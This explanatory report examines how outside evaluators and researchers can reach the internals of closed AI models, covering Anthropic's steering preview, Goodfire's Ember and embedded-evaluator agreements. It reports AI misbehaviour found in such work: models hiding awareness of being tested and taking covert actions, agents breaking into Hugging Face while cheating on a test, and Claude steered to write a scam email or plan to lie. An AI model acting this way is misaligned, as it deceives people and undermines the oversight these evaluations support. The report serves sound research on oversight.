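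The evidence for mislabelled features is stronger than the evidence for erratic steering. Ronge and colleagues generated text with some randomness and a single fixed seed, so the digression about soccer could be an accident of sampling. The feature's activation on "coffin" can't be, because activations on a given text don't depend on sampling. However, the researchers chose their examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their results show that bad labels are easy to find but not how common they are.

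To apply these results to Claude, they assume a weak form of universality, meaning that models with similar tasks, data and architecture end up with similar features. They couldn't check this without access to Claude. Anthropic's largest SAE also had about 1,000 times as many features as one layer of Llama Scope. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE became eleven in their largest. A larger SAE might separate coffee from coffins, or it might contain more features that nobody can tell apart. An outsider could test this with very little access to Claude, by sending it sentences about coffins and reading the value of one coffee feature.

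### Which questions need the closed model?

Open models are better for developing methods. Researchers found the errors in attribution patching by comparing its estimates with thousands of real patches, which would be slow and expensive through a restricted interface. Open models are also useful for studying how transformers work in general, such as how information about a name moves from one token to another. If a mechanism appears in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a closed transformer probably has something like it, although only a test on the closed model can confirm this.

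An open model is a poor substitute when the question is about one deployed model, particularly when the answer depends on how its developer trained it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian because of faulty examples in its training data. Studying Llama wouldn't have revealed this fault, since there is no reason to expect Llama to share it. An open model also couldn't show whether Claude Mythos Preview behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed its suspicion of being tested. The open model might produce a similar result, but that would be a finding about the open model.

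Open models can still reduce how much access a researcher needs to a closed one. A probe or steering vector made for Llama won't generally work on Claude, because the two models' activations can differ in length and their directions don't correspond. But the procedure for making one can carry over. A researcher could use an open model to choose the prompts, estimate how many examples a probe needs and find roughly which layers to look at. They could then request a few thousand activations from the closed model, fit a new probe on them and test it there.

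## Who outside the developers can reach internals today?

A researcher who wants access to a closed model's internals would struggle to find anyone to ask. Ordinary APIs don't return activations, and even the evaluators who work most closely with developers have mostly received text. Among the outside groups whose terms are public, only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an agreement that explicitly covers the internals of a leading developer's closed models. Public accounts of the agreement don't list the operations it includes.

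### The public and academics

Ordinary customers get text, a few log probabilities on some models, and sometimes fine-tuning. Anthropic's steering preview, covered in the next section, gave somewhat more access.

Academics can apply to developers' researcher programmes. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) mapped the programmes of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some developers subsidised researchers' use of the standard API. Researchers could sample text and often fine-tune models, but many couldn't get families of related models, the content filters, or base models (versions not yet trained to act as assistants). The programmes did not offer deeper access to the models.

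The mapping dates from August 2024, so it may not reflect what these programmes offer now. It shows that a developer can run a researcher access programme without giving anyone access to internals. Credits let academics run more prompts but don't give them access to activations. Harrington and Vermeulen also found that developers control admission, which lets them favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat.

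### Checkpoints, reasoning and missing safeguards

Evaluators get considerably more access than academics, but much of that access concerns which versions of a model they may test. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The organisations it worked with included Apollo, the British and American government AI safety institutes, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In July 2026, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

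Some evaluators also see the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers often hide it from customers or show them a summary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed staff. METR has said that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safeguards.

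Access to a model's chain of thought, to early checkpoints and to versions without safeguards is valuable, but none of it gives the evaluator activations. A model produces its chain of thought token by token, like any other text. An early checkpoint has different weights, but an evaluator who can only send it prompts still gets only text. Removing safeguards changes which requests the model answers.

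Text can still support experiments that ordinary customers can't run. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports on the study mentioned earlier, in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers needed permission to rewrite the reasoning, but not access to activations.

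No published account appears to show that METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute read a closed model's activations, computed its gradients or steered it before autumn 2026. Charnock and colleagues held the same view of outside evaluators in general. METR describes what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided as "access and tokens".

### What Apollo and AVERI asked for

Apollo Research published its case for deeper access in May 2026 with AVERI, an AI auditing institute. Their argument is based on evaluation awareness, where models recognise that they are being tested, often without writing it down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Apollo cites a 6.5% rate of unstated awareness, which Anthropic measured from activations, and a 0.8% rate of stated awareness.

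Apollo and AVERI treat raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards as a minimum. They add three proposals about internals:

1. **Activations by default.** Evaluators should receive intermediate activations wherever someone can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model rarely mentions tests.
2. **Steerable endpoints.** If a developer uses steering to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should get equivalent controls.
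3. **Parity.** Outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

The condition on activations has very little effect because Apollo also tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present, so a developer could never argue that there was no reason to suspect it. The closing recommendations omit the condition and list activations as part of the minimum. This fits the concern behind the proposal, because evaluators would have no specific reason to ask for activations if a model hid its suspicion well.

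Apollo argues for the request by claiming that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it suppresses what a model writes. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give this claim little support. White-box tools didn't help on the models they had trained more strongly against confessing, though the agent using the tools may have missed what the activations contained.

A developer could build a steerable endpoint without showing evaluators any internals. The developer would compute the vectors and fix the layers, the evaluator would choose a strength, and the endpoint would return text. The evaluator would then have to rely on the developer's vectors. If behaviour didn't change, the model might have had no suspicion to suppress, or the vector might have failed to suppress it. Reading activations would help to tell which. If behaviour did change, any equally large disturbance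 might have had the same effect, so the endpoint should also offer random vectors, which Anthropic used as a control in its own test.

Parity has a different weakness: outsiders have to know what the internal evaluators did. Anthropic describes its steering experiments in its system cards, so outside evaluators can ask for the same access. Under this rule, a developer that kept such experiments private, or never ran any, would not have to give outsiders steering access. The rule could even discourage developers from publishing their methods.

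The proposal doesn't specify layers or quantities, and the difference between a small request and a large one is enormous. Suppose an evaluator wants to run a probe on 50 tokens from each of 1,000 test conversations, using the 80-layer model from the data-volume examples:

```
one layer, sampled tokens:      1,000 × 50 × 16 KB  ≈ 0.8 GB
all layers, one long transcript
of 100,000 tokens:              100,000 × 1.31 MB   ≈ 131 GB
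```

The data in the first request covers the whole test and would fit on a memory stick. The data in the second covers one conversation with an agent. A developer could grant only the first request and still say that it provides activations. The proposal also doesn't ask for gradients, so it would support probes and steering but not attribution patching or attribution graphs.

Apollo Research accepts that sensitive work may have to take place in protected, isolated environments, and leaves the design of those environments to other researchers. It suggests that governments could require such access through guidance on the EU Code or through their own purchasing rules.

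### Using a model or studying it

In mid-2026, AI safety researchers debated a related gap, between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to everyone else. Its causes include unreleased models, delays before release, refusals caused by safeguards, and price. The main argument for closing the gap was that if AI greatly speeds up research, safety organisations without the best models will fall behind the companies they are meant to check.

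One reply was that studying an AI system requires different access from using it. Someone who wants help with programming or policy analysis needs the newest model, generous usage limits and few refusals, while someone studying the model needs to fine-tune it, access its internals and write the beginning of its answers. According to the same reply, access for study matters about as much as access for use.

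The distinction affects what a developer would have to build. If Anthropic gave every safety researcher its newest model through the ordinary API, it would close most of the gap in use, but interpretability researchers would be no better off. Activations from a two-year-old model wouldn't help anyone program faster, but they could support a good deal of research on how closed models work. An internals API could therefore start with an older model, whose secrets are worth less to competitors. Evaluators would still need more than that, because they have to judge the newest model.

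A lack of fine-tuning access may also affect users and evaluators differently. A proponent of equal access expected outsiders to lose little without it, since developers have already tuned their models for similar work. That may be true for users, but evaluators looking for hidden abilities would lose the technique that Hofstätter and colleagues recommended over prompting and steering.

Participants also disagreed about whether access would get easier. One expected companies to rely less and less on trusting their staff and to build internal tools that stay secure even if an adversary gets an employee's login. Outsiders could then use the same tools at little extra cost. If there were a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access, the added risk would be small, assuming outsiders are about as risky per person as employees. The same participant conceded that a fine-tuning API might still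 leak intellectual property and be misused.

Another participant had expected security to be the main obstacle, until Anthropic gave early access to Mythos mostly to organisations that run critical software. A research group with perfect security would still not have qualified, so outsiders who invest in security to win access may not get it.

### The September pledges

Events in the summer of 2026 shifted the discussion from giving outsiders APIs to placing outside evaluators within developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

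In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed a White House accord that included independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that all of these commitments are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources.

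At a company that runs interpretability experiments on its own models, an employee studying alignment might well have access to activations, steering vectors and trained SAEs. Whether an outsider with "employee-like" access also gets them depends on which employees' access the company means to match.

### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

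The agreement with METR goes further. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and only METR is on the highest tier.

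These accounts don't mention activations, gradients or steering. METR may have access to them, since Anthropic used NLAs and steering to assess Mythos Preview, but that depends on whether the risk assessment teams use those tools themselves. If they do, METR could check figures that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check, such as the share of turns in which Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested.

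Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from its reports. Removing architectural details could affect a report on internals, because readers need to know which layer a probe reads and how many layers the model has to judge the probe, and Anthropic might regard both as architecture. METR can say publicly that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

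Anthropic says it doesn't publish the underlying information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This works better for risk assessment than for science, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment whose data stays inside the company.

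### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as assessors. They receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

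The word "checkpoints" doesn't specify the level of access. Someone who can load a checkpoint and run their own code on it can perform all six access operations, but someone who can only send it prompts can perform none. The individual agreements suggest that Apollo and METR can only send prompts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's description of METR's work, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, refers to "sampling relevant checkpoints" from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

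| Evaluator and host | Published scale | What the published terms name | Activations, gradients or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Not mentioned |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Code, datasets, reasoning traces and rewards from training, queries to checkpoints | Not mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Not mentioned |
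| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; transcripts; internal tests | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | "Model internals"; internal signals during training | Internals named, operations not |

The terms for the first four don't rule out access to activations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can bring some of its own tools and request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide each request. But an evaluator on a six-week visit who requests something the host has never given outsiders may run out of time before getting an answer.

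Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the exception, and it also has a different purpose. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own software to analyse models during training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The fullest account of their access, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentions internal signals from the training process (*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). This work would normally require reading activations, and perhaps gradients, but no public account confirms either.

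Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. These ties don't make Goodfire's analysis wrong, but the outsider with the clearest access to internals is working mainly to help the developer fix its models, while evaluators who intend to check the developer's claims have no published right to the same data.

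### How far short of the pledge?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. It also criticises Goodfire's "deep access" as undefined. The critics mostly wanted more conversations with staff and more company documents, and few mentioned the lack of access to activations.

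OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its agreement with Apollo allows it to withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

Developers would have a weak case for refusing to share a few thousand activations on grounds of technical infeasibility, because public plug-ins already let standard serving software return them. Security is a weaker objection on site than for a public API, because the evaluators use the developer's equipment and the data can stay there. Intellectual property is a stronger objection, because even a small sample of activations reveals the width of the residual stream, and comparisons across layers reveal the model's depth.

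Outside researchers would also need more time to analyze more data. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details. Activations from the same records would have been thousands of times larger than the text.

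Some evidence about what OpenAI will allow should come from the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but its report should say if OpenAI refused a request for activations.

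## What did Anthropic's steering preview offer outsiders?

In mid-2024, Anthropic's Beta Steering API let a few outside developers change Claude's activations through controls for some of the model's labelled features. This was less access than most interpretability methods need, but more than the evaluators METR and Apollo got in 2026 under the published terms of their agreements.

### From the paper to the preview

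Templeton and colleagues published their features from Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65% of them never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

The paper's steering experiments show why outsiders might want such controls and why a developer might hesitate to release them. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. With a feature for scam emails set to 10 times its maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000. With a feature for secrecy at 5 times its maximum, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Steering could also make it more truthful. When told to forget a word, Claude would claim to have forgotten it, though a transformer can't do that. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflicts among those active just before this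 answer. When they turned it up, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

Later that week, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. Visitors to the chat website could click a bridge logo to talk to it. Those who asked for a love story got one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge. Visitors couldn't choose the feature or its strength, only chat with a model that Anthropic had already steered.

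The steering API gave users that choice. In late June, Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, told a conference that "a few beta testers" were trying it. He said they could find features for specific attributes and turn them up or down, and he hoped to give more developers access in the very near future (Albert, 2024, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*).

A week before the talk, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model than the one in the paper. Neither Albert nor the API's application form specified which model testers could steer. A feature dictionary is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, so if the API used the published features, testers were steering the older model.

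### What the form offered

On the undated application form, Anthropic offered testers:

- control over a subset of Claude's internal features
- documentation and example code
- possibly a Slack channel shared with Anthropic staff and other testers

In return, Anthropic asked testers to share what they built and give feedback. It expected more applicants than it could accept, and chose among them based on who they were and what they planned to do. Testers couldn't use the API in production or in anything their customers would see. Anthropic could monitor what they did, change or discontinue the API, and withdraw anyone's access at any time for any reason.

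The table compares this offer with Golden Gate Claude and with the tools that Anthropic's own researchers used for the paper.

| Operation | Golden Gate Claude | Beta Steering API, according to the form | Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| See which features are active on a prompt | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Turn a labelled feature up or down | No | Yes, for a subset | Yes |
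| Add a vector of one's own | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Compute gradients | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Use weight-derived quantities or train the model | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

The preview therefore offered part of one access operation, adding or replacing an activation. Testers could change the model's activations only through features that Anthropic had found, labelled and chosen to include. By comparison, Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a public service for open-weight models where users can steer with any feature on the site or enter their own vector.

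With this access, a researcher could choose a feature, vary its strength and observe how Claude's answers changed, but couldn't fit a probe, patch an activation or compute a contrastive vector. Unless the documentation included a way to see which features were active on a prompt, they also couldn't have found the internal-conflict feature as Anthropic's team did, and would have had to guess from the labels.

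Having only ready-made features may not have limited outsiders' steering much. Templeton and colleagues compared features for seven concepts with vectors computed from one or two examples with the concept and one or two without. The vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts and had no useful effect for the other five. But the team had picked concepts whose features were already known to work, and they noted that vectors built from more examples might do as well as features or better.

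The preview's terms added to the limits that the missing operations placed on research. Testers agreed not to use steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training, which seems to rule out repeating the scam-email experiment. An auditor would want to run that kind of test to see how well Claude's safeguards work. Testers also had no assurance that the same model and features would still be available in a month, so a longer study might be impossible to finish or repeat.

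### What became of it

None of the testers appears to have published a project or finding. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since Anthropic asked them to share their work publicly and told them their participation wouldn't be confidential. There may just have been very few testers. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced when the preview ended.

By April 2026, Anthropic no longer listed steering among its previews. *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) lists nine, including Claude for Word and an automated code reviewer, and says the company sometimes removes features that don't work out. An invitation-only programme might not appear on such a list, so steering's absence doesn't prove that all access had ended.

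One possible reason is that steering has little commercial value. Goedecke argues, in a post on why so few products use steering, that a model's developer can train it to behave differently, while customers can't steer because they have neither weights nor activations. This may explain why steering never became an ordinary product, but the argument applies much less to researchers, who steer to find out what a feature causes, which they couldn't learn by retraining the model.

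### The October 2024 study

Anthropic's own tests gave it another reason for caution. On 25 October 2024, it published Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which measured what happens to Claude 3 Sonnet when someone turns up a labelled feature. The team chose 29 features from the largest dictionary. Most concerned social bias, politics or neutrality, but a few, such as one for Asian food, had little to do with any of these. The researchers tested each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, using four sources of questions:

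- **MMLU**, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, for general knowledge
- **PubMedQA**, for knowledge of medical research
- **BBQ**, for nine kinds of social bias, such as bias about age or disability
- **Questions written by language models**, for opinions on abortion and immigration

For each question, the researchers generated ten answers and counted how often Claude chose each option, so the results are somewhat noisy. They would have preferred log probabilities, which are more precise, but getting them from the steered model would have taken significant engineering work.

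The meaning of a strength of 0 is unclear. Anthropic describes its method as adding a constant amount of the feature, but refers readers for details to the earlier paper, in which the team fixed the feature's value. Adding zero leaves the model unchanged, whereas fixing a feature at zero switches it off. The study treats 0 as the baseline, so if the team fixed values, the baseline was a model with one feature switched off. This makes no difference on text where the feature would have been inactive anyway.

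### How far the controls could turn

MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply at more extreme strengths. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and was surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. The results on PubMedQA were similar. The limits of the range are approximate because Anthropic tested only nine strengths.

The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how Claude's output changes with steering strength. The researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a strength of 0, the completions used both "he" and "she". At 5, Claude used "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it ignored the request and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

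Some of the most striking demonstrations from May used strengths well beyond this range. Anthropic set one feature to 10 times its maximum to make the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to 10 times its maximum to make it write the scam email. Neither feature was among the 29, so nobody has reported how much these settings reduced the model's general abilities.

### Intended and unintended effects

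Within the range of −5 to 5, many features had the effects their labels suggested. The political questions gave the clearest results. The table shows the percentage-point change in each answer's share as the team raised a feature from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion views | +50 | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Not stated | +3.9 |
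| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | Not stated | −25 |

The pro-life feature had the intended effect on answers about abortion. But it also moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature about immigrants did, even though it doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration. This may be partly because the immigration feature's label is narrow, since someone can oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to jobs.

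The result for political neutrality is also hard to interpret. The share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. But if each question had two options, a model that answered at random would score 50%. Accuracy on MMLU didn't fall much at these steering strengths, so the model wasn't answering everything at random, but it may have answered questions of opinion that way.

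On the BBQ benchmark, the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10%, the opposite of what a user might expect from its label. Anthropic suggests the model may have brought up gender too much, which the benchmark counts as bias. An automated method generated the label from text on which the feature is active. Labels made this way give the topic but don't indicate which way the feature will push the answer. The same feature raised the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active on text about age.

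Two features gave better results. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias but slightly lowered accuracy. These results might interest developers who want to reduce bias, but the two features are the best of 29, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether the steered model would be pleasant or useful to talk to.

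Durmus and colleagues also tried to get the same effects with ordinary instructions. Five prompts on abortion, from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition, moved the share of anti-abortion answers between 12.8% and 83.0%, a span of 70 points, compared with 50 for the pro-life feature. The prompts had side effects too, moving the share of anti-immigration answers between 16.3% and 51.5%. Their effects were not entirely predictable, since Claude gave more anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion generally (83%) than when told to oppose it strongly (68%).

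So an ordinary customer could have shifted these answers at least as far as a tester with the steering API. This weakens the case for using steering to control a model, but not for using it to study one, because steering changes a particular part of the model's computation, whereas a prompt changes its input. Anthropic's study blurred this distinction slightly by steering during the question as well as the answer, so the feature may also have changed how the model understood the question. The team suggests steering only the answer in future, which would require an API that lets researchers choose which tokens to steer.

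### Turning one control without seeing the others

Anthropic measured all these effects from Claude's answers. An outsider with the Beta Steering API could therefore have run the same study, if the subset of features it offered included the 29 studied. They would have found that the pro-life feature affects answers about immigration, but would have had no way to find out why.

Overlap between features is one possible reason. Feature directions are only almost at right angles, so moving an activation along one direction also moves it a little along others. The toy SAE from the beginning shows this. For the activation (3, 1), the first feature has a value of 2.5 and the other two are inactive. Suppose a user fixes the third feature, whose direction is (0.6, −0.8), at 5:

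```
new activation:            (3, 1) + 5 × (0.6, -0.8) = (6, -3)
first feature, before:     3 - 0.5 = 2.5
first feature, afterwards: 6 - 0.5 = 5.5
```

The user has changed only the third feature, but the first has more than doubled because the directions overlap by 0.6. Overlaps in a real model are much smaller, but steering at 5 times a feature's maximum with an overlap of 0.1 still adds half of that maximum to another feature, and a large dictionary contains millions of features that might be affected. A user who receives only text would see a strange answer, without the feature values that would immediately reveal the side effect.

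Other explanations are possible. The layers after the change may connect two concepts whose directions don't overlap, perhaps because people who hold one opinion often hold the other. The feature's label may be wrong or incomplete. Any change of that size might also have had the same effect. The form didn't offer random vectors as a control, but a tester could have steered with unrelated features instead. If a feature for Asian food changed answers about immigration as much as the pro-life feature did, the effect would have little to do with opinions on abortion.

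When steering has no effect, the result is just as hard to interpret. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond strongly to what a model reads from features that strongly affect what it writes. Turning up a feature that only responds to what the model reads has no visible effect on the text. A tester who turned up a deception feature and saw no change therefore couldn't conclude that Claude has no tendency to deceive, because the feature might only detect deception in other people's writing.

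Seeing which features are active would give testers limited help in finding the ones that affect an answer. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much the answer changed when they switched it off. Estimates based on gradients had a correlation of 0.81 with that change. Anthropic's researchers could compute these estimates for millions of features and then test the few that seemed to matter. Testers could switch off only the features in the subset, and they had little to guide them on where to start.

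Without that guidance, the only way to find side effects is to test for them one at a time, which requires generating a lot of text. *Mind the Performance Gap*, a later test of steering on Llama models, used a small sample of 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Checking 29 features at nine strengths with ten answers per question, as Anthropic did, would take about 446,000 answers on that sample (29 × 9 × 171 × 10). Those answers would measure only general knowledge, so a side effect on opinions about immigration would go unnoticed until someone tested for it.

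## What did Goodfire's Ember offer, and what became of it?

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let users see which of a model's features were active and change them, whereas Anthropic's application form had mentioned only changing them. Ember ran on Meta's open-weight Llama models, so it tested the design of an internals API but not whether a developer would give access to the internals of a closed model.

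### From a preview to a public service

Goodfire's first release, on 25 September 2024, was a chat website for Llama 3 8B. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of 32, using a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. It also tried web text, but the resulting features worked less well for chat. Goodfire suspected that many of the features behind a chatbot's style are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text lacks.

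The website suggested features for users to change. For a chosen token in the answer, the server ranked features by gradient:

```
M         = logit of the chosen token − mean of all logits
score(i)  = gradient of M with respect to feature i, summed over tokens
```

Subtracting the mean logit leaves out features that raise every logit equally. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, M for the first token is 4 − 7/3, or about 1.67, and a feature that adds 1 to all three doesn't change it. Users saw the labels of the top features but not the gradients, which shows that a provider can use gradients to guide researchers without letting them request any.

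In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presented steering as an addition to prompting, for cases where rewording the prompt no longer helps. Goodfire released Ember on 23 December for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and published the SAEs behind it on 10 January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that the SAE for the 8B model is at layer 19 and has an average of 91 features active per token, while the one for the 70B model is at layer 50 and has an average of 121.

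### The calls

Users wrote Python programs that sent requests to Goodfire's servers. The table lists the main calls from Goodfire's *Accessing Features* and its reference for variants, the company's name for edited models.

| Call | What the user supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| search | A phrase, such as "formal writing style" | Features with similar labels |
| neighbors | One or more features | The features closest to them |
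| inspect | A conversation | The most active features |
| contrast | Two sets of conversations | Features that distinguish each set from the other |
| activations | A conversation | The value of every feature on every token |
| set | A feature and a strength | A variant with that feature turned up or down |
| set_when | A condition and one or more edits | A variant that applies the edits only when the condition holds |
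| abort_when | A condition | A variant that stops writing when the condition holds |

The inspect call could summarise a feature's activity by its frequency (the number of tokens on which it was active), mean, maximum or sum. If a feature has values of 0, 0, 2 and 1 on four tokens, its frequency is 2, its mean 0.75, its maximum 2 and its sum 3. The default was frequency, which gives a higher score to a feature that is weakly active on many tokens than to one that is strongly active on a single token. A researcher looking for a brief sign of deception would do better with the maximum.

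The contrast call took two sets of examples instead of a phrase. In Goodfire's documentation, one set contains an ordinary reply to "Hi how are you?" and the other contains a reply in pirate speech. This resembles the contrastive steering vector described earlier, but the user got labelled features instead of a new direction. Another call, rerank, sorted these features by how well they matched a phrase.

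Users could train classifiers on the feature values returned by the activations call. Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the values. Using only three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", the tree was right 75% of the time. The labels make the tree easy to read, but its accuracy would be more informative alongside that of an ordinary text classifier.

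Users could read and change the model only through the features in Goodfire's dictionary. None of the documented calls returned raw activations, gradients or the SAE's error term, and users could not add their own vectors or patch in activations from another run.

### From a query to a steered answer

Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial for Llama 3 8B, contains a complete example. The user wants the model to talk like a pirate, but only about whales:

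```
search "whales"              →  "Whales and their characteristics"
search "talk like a pirate"  →  "The model should roleplay as a pirate"
rule: when the whale feature is above 0.1, set the pirate feature to 0.5
```

The second search returned five features, and the user took the first. The others included one for mentions of rum and one for the model's turn to speak when playing an expert. Search compares the user's phrase with the features' labels, so it can return features that have little to do with the behaviour the user wants.

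While the model processes the question and generates its answer, the server checks the whale feature's value. If the value exceeds 0.1, the server changes the pirate feature, keeping the SAE's error term, and runs the remaining layers. The model answered a question about squids normally. When the user asked about whales, it began "Whales, matey!" and called them the largest creatures in the seven seas.

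Users could combine conditions with "and" and "or", compare two features, or describe a condition in words and let the service pick the features. They could also use conditions to trigger their own functions. AI Engineer's *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025) recounts a demonstration by Mark Bissell of Goodfire, in which a program watched for features about drinks. When asked what to drink with pizza, the model started with general remarks. When the model reached soft drinks, the program inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the model did so in the same answer. Bissell thought the model would otherwise have suggested a generic cola, but he didn't show the answer without the instruction.

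### What a strength of 0.5 meant

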